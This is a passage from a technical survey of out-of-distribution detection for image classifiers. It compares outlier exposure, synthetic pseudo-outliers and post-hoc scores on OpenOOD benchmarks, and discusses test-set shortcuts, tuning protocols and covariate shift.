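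### Other tests that change the source

*Dream the Impossible* (2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which generates outlier images with Stable Diffusion, and compared several ways of choosing what to generate, using the same number of images each time. All of the outliers are synthetic, but one set shows real classes because its prompts were the names of the 900 ImageNet classes left out of ImageNet-100. The AUROCs below use ImageNet-100 as ID.

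| What the generator draws | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classes, by name | 87.8% |
| Class embeddings with random noise | 89.9% |
| Points halfway between two class embeddings | 90.8% |
| Class embeddings with learned noise | 91.5% |
| Dream-OOD's low-density embeddings | 92.0% |

The broad set of real classes gave the worst result. *Dream the Impossible* argues that outliers near the edge of the ID data are more useful for training, which would explain why 900 mostly unrelated classes help less. The OOD test sets may also matter, since they contain plants, scenes and textures, whereas most ImageNet classes are animals and objects. Real photographs of those 900 classes might do better, because the generated images may lack variety or contain artefacts.

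With CIFAR-100 as ID, named classes were again the worst and Dream-OOD the best, though the order of the methods in between changed. FPR95 was 49.9% with named classes and 40.3% with Dream-OOD. The energy score of a classifier trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 80.2%, so even named classes brought most of the improvement that Dream-OOD did.

*Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports a less encouraging result for real outliers. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class, here ten. When a classifier was trained on these images with the OE loss, adding random noise or one particular real dataset as outliers gave only a very small improvement. The paper instead proposes making outliers by corrupting the original training images. It warns that the corruption must destroy the class, because otherwise using the corrupted images as outliers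 would harm both accuracy and detection.

### Would a better real collection widen the gap?

None of these experiments compares synthetic outliers with the best real ones. Textures are a small and narrow collection, and they weren't chosen to resemble the test inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID, both versions of PSupCon still accepted about 36% of CIFAR-100 images, which leaves plenty of room for a collection with more relevant animals and objects to do better. The TinyImageNet result suggests that apparent similarity isn't enough, but it comes from a single collection that may have contained ID classes.

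POEM, which carefully selects its outliers from a large pool of real images, had an average FPR95 of about 2.5% on CIFAR-10. Its network, loss and OOD datasets differ from those in the PSupCon experiment, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, POEM's result makes it unwise to treat 0.3 points as the general advantage of real outliers.

Better synthetic outliers could narrow the gap again. The PSupCon experiment tests only one mixing rule, and its pseudo-features improved detection mainly on scenes.

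The usual choice of test data may also favour real outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that a model trained on outliers from another dataset tends to learn the differences in appearance between the datasets. If the outliers are sharper than the ID images, for example, a detector could learn to reject sharp images. It would then do well on any OOD test set that is also sharp, without learning to recognise unfamiliar objects. Pseudo-features made only from ID images can't teach that shortcut. A fairer test would take the ID classes, the training outliers and the unknown test classes from the same dataset.

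Average FPR95 also leaves out any loss of accuracy on known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that OE reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by more than 10% under covariate shift. *BootOOD* suggests that a classifier may also lose accuracy on ordinary ID images when it has to accommodate a wide variety of outliers. Neither the VOS comparison nor the PSupCon experiment tested real against synthetic outliers on blurred or restyled images of known classes.

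## Rankings on shared benchmarks

The matched experiments in the previous section isolate the effect of the outliers, but each covers only one or two detectors. OpenOOD v1.5, the shared benchmark from the first section, compares about 40 methods on the same data and tests. Zhang and colleagues released it in 2023 and published a revised account in 2024.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

The benchmark has four ID datasets, each with its own tests and, in three cases, a set of real outliers for training.

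| ID data | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
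| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | None |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images, and OpenImage-O comes from OpenImages. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues chose the near-OOD test sets by image content. This was hard for ImageNet because its classes are so varied, and they instead classed a test set as near-OOD if existing detectors performed poorly on it.

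An earlier version of the benchmark allowed training outliers to share classes with the test outliers, which made detection an ordinary classification task. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that TinyImageNet doesn't use and removed 203 related to the CIFAR classes, which left 597. They also removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with CIFAR. They left out the resized scenes and objects in which Tack and colleagues had found artefacts.

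On CIFAR and ImageNet-200, each method trains a ResNet-18 three times, usually for 100 epochs, though methods with official settings use those where possible. On the full ImageNet, each result comes from a single ResNet-50. The near-OOD and far-OOD results are unweighted averages over their test sets, so each of the two near-OOD sets counts for half of the near-OOD result.

### Results on CIFAR

The table gives AUROCs and classification accuracies in per cent. The official code for CIDER and NPOS has no way to measure accuracy.

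| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | 94.63 | 88.30 | 81.41 | 76.84 |
| Rotation prediction | 92.68 | 96.62 | 95.35 | 76.43 | 88.40 | 76.03 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 94.30 | 78.47 | 81.53 | 76.34 |
| CSI | 89.51 | 92.00 | 91.16 | 71.45 | 66.31 | 61.60 |
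| CIDER | 90.71 | 94.71 | – | 73.10 | 80.49 | – |
| VOS | 87.70 | 90.83 | 94.31 | 80.93 | 81.32 | 77.20 |
| NPOS | 89.78 | 94.07 | – | 78.35 | 82.29 | – |
| Best post-hoc score | 90.64 | 93.48 | 95.06 | 81.05 | 82.92 | 77.25 |

The last row shows the result of the best post-hoc score in each column, which was a different score each time. This slightly overstates how well post-hoc detection works, because a user wouldn't know in advance which score to choose.

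Outlier exposure (OE) has the highest near-OOD AUROC on both datasets, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 points on CIFAR-100. It doesn't lead on far-OOD images, where it is seven points behind rotation prediction on CIFAR-100.

Training on real outliers isn't enough to produce this lead. Three other methods in the benchmark also do so, and their near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-100 range from 77.07% to 80.95%. All three do slightly worse than the maximum logit of an ordinary classifier, which needs no outliers.

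Results on CIFAR-10 support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that training methods excel on small datasets. Rotation prediction and LogitNorm beat the best post-hoc scores there by about two points on near-OOD images and three on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, however, no training method that avoids outlier data beats the maximum logit on near-OOD images.

Some methods' results are easier to interpret when compared with those of the post-hoc score they build on. VOS adds pseudo-features to energy-based detection, but its near-OOD AUROC is almost the same as that of the energy score on an ordinary classifier, at 87.70% against 87.58% on CIFAR-10 and 80.93% against 80.91% on CIFAR-100. On far-OOD images, its AUROC is 1.6 points higher than the energy score's with CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points lower with CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with the earlier argument about Gaussian tails.

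CIDER uses the nearest-neighbour distance. The same distance on an ordinary classifier's features has a near-OOD AUROC of 90.64% on CIFAR-10, about the same as CIDER's, and 80.18% on CIFAR-100, seven points higher than CIDER's. CIDER still does extremely well on images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 97.17% when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. PSupCon's compact classes showed the same pattern, with good results on far-OOD images and poor results on near-OOD images.

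CSI is the clearest case of a method that lowers classification accuracy, scoring 3.9 points below an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 points below on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop. Training the network to separate rotated copies may use capacity it needs for a hundred fine classes, or the shared setup may not suit the method.

### One test set produces the lead of outlier exposure

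Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's lead on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between its training outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. *RankOOD* (2026) reprints the benchmark's AUROCs, in per cent, for each test set, which makes it possible to check this explanation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ID, TinyImageNet OOD | CIFAR-10 ID, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-100 ID, TinyImageNet OOD | CIFAR-100 ID, CIFAR-10 OOD |
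|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.11 | 90.54 | 99.89 | 76.70 |
| LogitNorm | 93.70 | 90.95 | 82.37 | 74.57 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 91.56 | 89.73 | 83.34 | 77.02 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.87 | 87.19 | 82.07 | 78.47 |

The results support this explanation. With CIFAR-100 as ID, OE detects TinyImageNet almost perfectly but does worse than MSP at detecting CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as ID, OE beats MSP by 3.4 points on detecting CIFAR-100, but LogitNorm does slightly better than OE without using any outliers.

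The training outliers and TinyImageNet share no classes, so OE hasn't simply learned to recognise the test classes. But both sets consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, while both CIFAR datasets come from the Tiny Images collection. A network could therefore reject nearly every TinyImageNet picture by recognising how shrunken ImageNet photographs look. An AUROC of 99.89% on unfamiliar everyday objects is hard to explain without this shortcut, which is described at the end of the previous section.

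It can't account for everything, though. With CIFAR-10 as ID, OE also reached 99.60% on house numbers and 96.58% on Places365, neither of which comes from ImageNet. It was weakest on handwritten digits, where it scored 90.22% compared with 92.63% for MSP, and that result alone kept it from ranking first on far-OOD images.

ImageNet-200 gives a cleaner estimate of what the outliers contribute because its ID images and training outliers come from the same collection, so the network can't separate them by source. Compared with MSP, OE raises AUROC from 80.38% to 82.34% on SSB-hard and from 86.29% to 87.35% on NINCO, but lowers it on all three far-OOD sets, including from 92.80% to 90.30% on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. The average near-OOD gain is 1.5 points, compared with 8.0 points on CIFAR-100.

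### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run CSI, VOS or NPOS on the full ImageNet, and they didn't test OE there because they had no suitable training outliers. The figures are again AUROCs in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 84.84 | 89.02 | – | – |
| Rotation prediction | 81.59 | 92.56 | 76.52 | 90.00 |
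| LogitNorm | 82.66 | 93.04 | 74.62 | 91.54 |
| CIDER | 80.58 | 90.66 | 68.97 | 92.18 |
| VOS | 82.51 | 91.00 | – | – |
| NPOS | 79.40 | 94.49 | – | – |
| Best post-hoc score | 83.69 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

Accuracy hardly separates the methods here. On ImageNet-200 it was 85.82% for OE, 86.23% for VOS and 86.37% for an ordinary classifier.

Training methods generally don't beat post-hoc scores on these datasets. NPOS is an exception for far-OOD images on ImageNet-200, but it has the lowest near-OOD AUROC in the table. On the full ImageNet, ASH is the best post-hoc score in both columns. It sets most of a layer's activations to zero and simplifies the rest before computing a score. ASH does badly on CIFAR-10, where its near-OOD AUROC is 75.27%.

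Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training methods need larger networks or longer training. The comparison on the full ImageNet may also put these methods at a disadvantage. If a method had no official weights, the team fine-tuned an existing classifier for 30 passes over the training data at a low learning rate, which may not be enough to reshape the classifier's features.

Some changes to training do improve detection. AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each image, was designed for robustness, not detection. On the full ImageNet, it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best result in the benchmark, but raised MSP's by only 1.5 points. It also raised classification accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63%. Zhang and colleagues think varied training images make the network rely less on superficial patterns, which OOD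 images can also contain.

### Training recipes and post-hoc scores

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a larger study, finds that better general training usually does not give better detection, contrary to what the AugMix result suggests. It applies 21 post-hoc scores to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. The tests include near-OOD and far-OOD images, digits and clothing from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and synthetic patterns. Some of the results follow, with AUROC averaged over all scores and test sets.

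| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| Blending pairs of images (MixUp) | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| Patching pairs of images (CutMix) | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| Supervised contrast (SupCon) | 77.37% | 79.02% |
| Second TorchVision recipe | 80.92% | 74.33% |
| Strong adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.62% |

Only two of the other 55 networks have a higher mean AUROC than the ordinary one. Across all the networks, accuracy and detection have a rank correlation of about 0.04. Detection tends to improve with accuracy up to the level of ordinary training and then declines. The most accurate network was trained with the second TorchVision recipe, which combines MixUp, CutMix and other forms of regularisation. It scores almost 15 points lower than the ordinary network at detecting OOD images.

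*One Model, Many Behaviors* links the decline to features that become more compressed from MixUp to CutMix to the TorchVision recipe. SupCon does well in SSD+ and KNN+, which pair it with a distance that suits it, but poorly in this study, which averages over 21 scores, many of which rely on logits.

The kind of OOD data accounts for 34% of the variance in the study's AUROCs, the training recipe for 10% and the score for 7%. The particular combination of recipe and score accounts for another 21%, more than recipe and score do separately. A score that works well with one network may therefore work badly with another, so a ranking of post-hoc scores on one kind of network can't be trusted for others.

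Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they changed the type of network. Two vision transformers had accuracies above 81%, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but didn't detect OOD images noticeably better. ASH did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet, while a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance did much better.

### RankOOD: a newer method in the same ranking

RankOOD trains the classifier to put all the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class. For a dog, the order might be dog, cat, truck. The method takes these orders from an already trained classifier and learns them with a loss called ListMLE. If the correct order is π_1 to π_K, the loss is

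L = −Σ_i log [exp(f_{π_i}) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(f_{π_j})]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalizes the model for choosing the wrong runner-up among the remaining classes, and later terms do the same for each subsequent rank.

Suppose an image of a dog gets logits of 3 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. The probability of the order dog, cat, truck is 0.705 × 0.881 = 0.62. An unfamiliar image with logits of 3, 0 and 2 gets the same MSP of 70.5%, but the probability of the expected order is only 0.705 × 0.119 = 0.08. The probability of the expected order can reveal an unfamiliar image that MSP would miss.

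In a network trained on CIFAR-10, images classified as airplanes had the expected class in the ninth position with probability 0.92 when the first eight were right. For CIFAR-100 images, the probability fell to 0.55. Training with ListMLE also improved detection with MSP, energy and other standard scores, so most of the gain seems to come from the training rather than the new score.

*RankOOD* compares FPR95 on OpenOOD's three smaller ID datasets. OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Average near-OOD FPR95 is 34.29% for OE and 44.79% for RankOOD, the lowest among methods trained without outliers. According to the paper, OE's result is biased towards the outliers seen in training.

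The last column below shows how much this matters by leaving TinyImageNet out of the near-OOD tests for both CIFAR datasets. It keeps the ImageNet-200 result.

| Method | Original average | Average without TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 34.29% | 50.09% |
| RankOOD | 44.79% | 47.06% |
| LogitNorm | 49.56% | 54.90% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.60% | 55.60% |

Without TinyImageNet, RankOOD is ahead of OE by three points. It also leads on ImageNet-200 alone, with 50.05% against 52.30% for OE. The large advantage of real outliers in the published ranking therefore depends on a single test set, TinyImageNet. Real outliers might still help more with a better collection or a different loss.

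### Validation images are outliers too

Many methods have settings, such as k for the nearest-neighbour distance, that earlier papers sometimes chose on the test data. OpenOOD instead sets aside validation images and uses the settings with the highest AUROC on them. For CIFAR, the validation set has 1,000 ID images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test data. For ImageNet, the OOD part is 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

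This is a clear improvement, but the validation images are still real outliers. Zhang and colleagues also use them to choose the best version of each network during training, so a method that the benchmark lists as training "without outlier data" may have benefited from real outliers. The validation images also come from the same collection as one of the test sets, although the classes don't overlap, so tuning may favour settings that suit that collection.

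Tuning on validation outliers probably has a much smaller effect than training on outliers. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, which follows the same protocol, ASH has seven candidate settings, so the choice carries at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits of information about the validation data, whereas OE adjusts every weight in the network. MSP, the maximum logit and energy have no settings to tune. Still, a user without outliers can't reproduce this tuning, so the benchmark's figures for methods with many settings may be somewhat optimistic.

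Tuning on test data can apparently hide much larger problems. Zhang and colleagues list OpenGAN, which trains a generator and discriminator on features, among the methods that earlier papers tuned this way. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark is 53.71%, barely better than guessing, though other differences in the setup may have contributed to the low score.

### Scores copied from other papers

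Running 40 methods takes a lot of computation, so researchers often copy results from earlier papers. *RankOOD* takes its baseline results, including the standard deviations, from OpenOOD. This is reasonable when the protocols match, but here they don't quite. RankOOD trains for 300 to 500 passes over the training data, while most of the benchmark's networks on these datasets train for 100. Each pass on CIFAR-100 also takes 14.3 seconds for RankOOD, compared with 5.3 seconds for LogitNorm. Some of RankOOD's lead may come from longer training.

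The copied table also wrongly labels the benchmark's ImageNet-200 results as "TinyImageNet", which is a different dataset. The near-OOD tests for these results are SSB-hard and NINCO.

Leaving out a method can change a ranking as much as an incorrect score can. *RankOOD* ranks its own method third on far-OOD images, with an average AUROC of 89.65%, but leaves out rotation prediction, VOS and NPOS. Rotation prediction averages 92.53% in the benchmark's figures, which would rank it first, above the table's highest score of 91.17%.

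Old scores can greatly understate a method's performance. When Seifi and colleagues compare methods, they list OE with an AUROC of 75.56% on CIFAR-10, apparently from an earlier evaluation. In OpenOOD, OE scores at least 90.22% on each of the six OOD test sets for CIFAR-10. The networks, training outliers or tests may have differed, but the gap is so large that the older figure is poor evidence that a method outperforms training with real outliers. The matched comparison in the previous section doesn't depend on this figure, because Seifi and colleagues trained those networks themselves.

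### Rankings under covariate shift

The standard rankings use clean ID images, but OpenOOD's full-spectrum detection test includes altered ones. For ImageNet, these are 10,000 corrupted images, a collection of images in other styles, and newly collected photographs of the same classes.

Under full-spectrum evaluation on the full ImageNet, MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls from 76.02% to 60.79%, and its far-OOD AUROC falls from 85.23% to 72.32%. MOS, which first sorts the classes into groups, has the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. AugMix helps again when combined with SHE, a score that compares the feature with a stored pattern for each class. It raises near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best full-spectrum result, but far-OOD AUROC stays at about 83%.

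The benchmark doesn't test OE on the full ImageNet, so these results can't show what real outliers do to a classifier under covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this on CIFAR-10, using OpenOOD's code and its 597 classes of training outliers. It trains a ResNet-18 with and without OE, three times each, and measures accuracy on three kinds of altered data:

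- images with 15 kinds of corruption;
- nine matching classes from STL-10, another set of labelled photographs;
- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes.

This experiment produced the accuracy loss of more than 10% mentioned in the previous section. The paper attributes the loss to OE training the network to be uncertain about a very wide range of images, which can include unusual pictures of known classes.

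The choice of outliers may have made the loss of accuracy worse. STL-10 consists of ImageNet photographs, and so does a large part of CINIC-10. If the network has learned to treat the look of ImageNet photographs as a sign of an outlier, it will also be uncertain about an ImageNet photograph of a dog. This shortcut would explain both the near-perfect detection of TinyImageNet and part of the lost accuracy, though it wouldn't directly explain the errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Testing OE with outliers from another source would help show whether the network relies on this shortcut.

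The paper also reports a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary ID images. OpenOOD found only a small loss, from 95.06% to 94.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.25% to 76.84% on CIFAR-100. The two experiments use nearly the same setup, so it is unclear why their results differ. Neither compares OE with pseudo-outliers under covariate shift, but CnC raises many false alarms on restyled dogs and horses, which suggests that pseudo-outliers can cause similar problems.

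### Can a K-class classifier detect unknown classes at all?

The same paper makes a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect benchmark. A classifier trained on K known classes learns to predict which of them an image belongs to. The usual scores measure either how uncertain that prediction is or how far the image's features are from the training features. Neither is the same as measuring whether the image belongs to an unknown class.

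In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was then tested on images of dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

ID images can also produce high uncertainty, because many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes and a good classifier should be unsure how to label them. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 large networks and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images.

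To measure how much of the error comes from the features, the paper trains a linear classifier on features labelled as ID or OOD, which a real detector would not have. It treats the remaining error as irreducible for any score computed from those features. This error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD even for the largest network it tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on web-scale data. ImageNet-OOD is a set of unfamiliar classes chosen to avoid other differences from ImageNet.

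This error isn't necessarily irreducible, because a score doesn't have to be linear. In the earlier example, ID inputs come from N(0,1) and outliers come equally from N(4,1) and N(−4,1). The best linear score has an AUROC of about 50%, while the distance from 0 reaches 99.5%. The overlap in large networks may be real, but a linear classifier's errors aren't enough to establish it.

The paper also found that useful information about OOD images often lies in only a few directions of the feature space. Keeping only the directions that best suited a given OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but those directions made detection worse on other OOD datasets. ID data alone therefore can't determine which directions to use, which is also the central difficulty for pseudo-features.

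A more accurate model of the ID features does not necessarily help either. The paper fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As it did so, the model described the ID features less accurately but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. This counts against the idea that methods such as VOS would work if they estimated the shape of each class correctly.

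*One Model, Many Behaviors* supports the objection for some scores and weakens it for others. MSP was much worse at detection when the network had misclassified the ID images, as expected if it mostly measures uncertainty about the label. But for the ordinary network, all 21 scores separated even misclassified ID images from OOD images better than chance. Two scores based on richer feature information were barely affected by whether the network had classified the ID images correctly, so they evidently respond to something other than uncertainty about the label.

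The objection also applies most directly to networks trained only to classify. Rotation prediction trains the network to learn more than the class labels require, and on CIFAR-10 it beats every post-hoc score in OpenOOD. But on CIFAR-100 it scores below MSP on near-OOD images, so learning more about an image doesn't guarantee learning what distinguishes its class from similar ones.

An extra class trains a network more directly to detect unknown inputs, but the paper finds that it works only when the training outliers resemble those in the test. In its experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two outlier classes are an unusually narrow choice, and the broad collections in earlier experiments did much better.

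The paper calls for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such an estimate still requires real outliers or an assumption about where they lie, for the reasons given in the section on real outliers.
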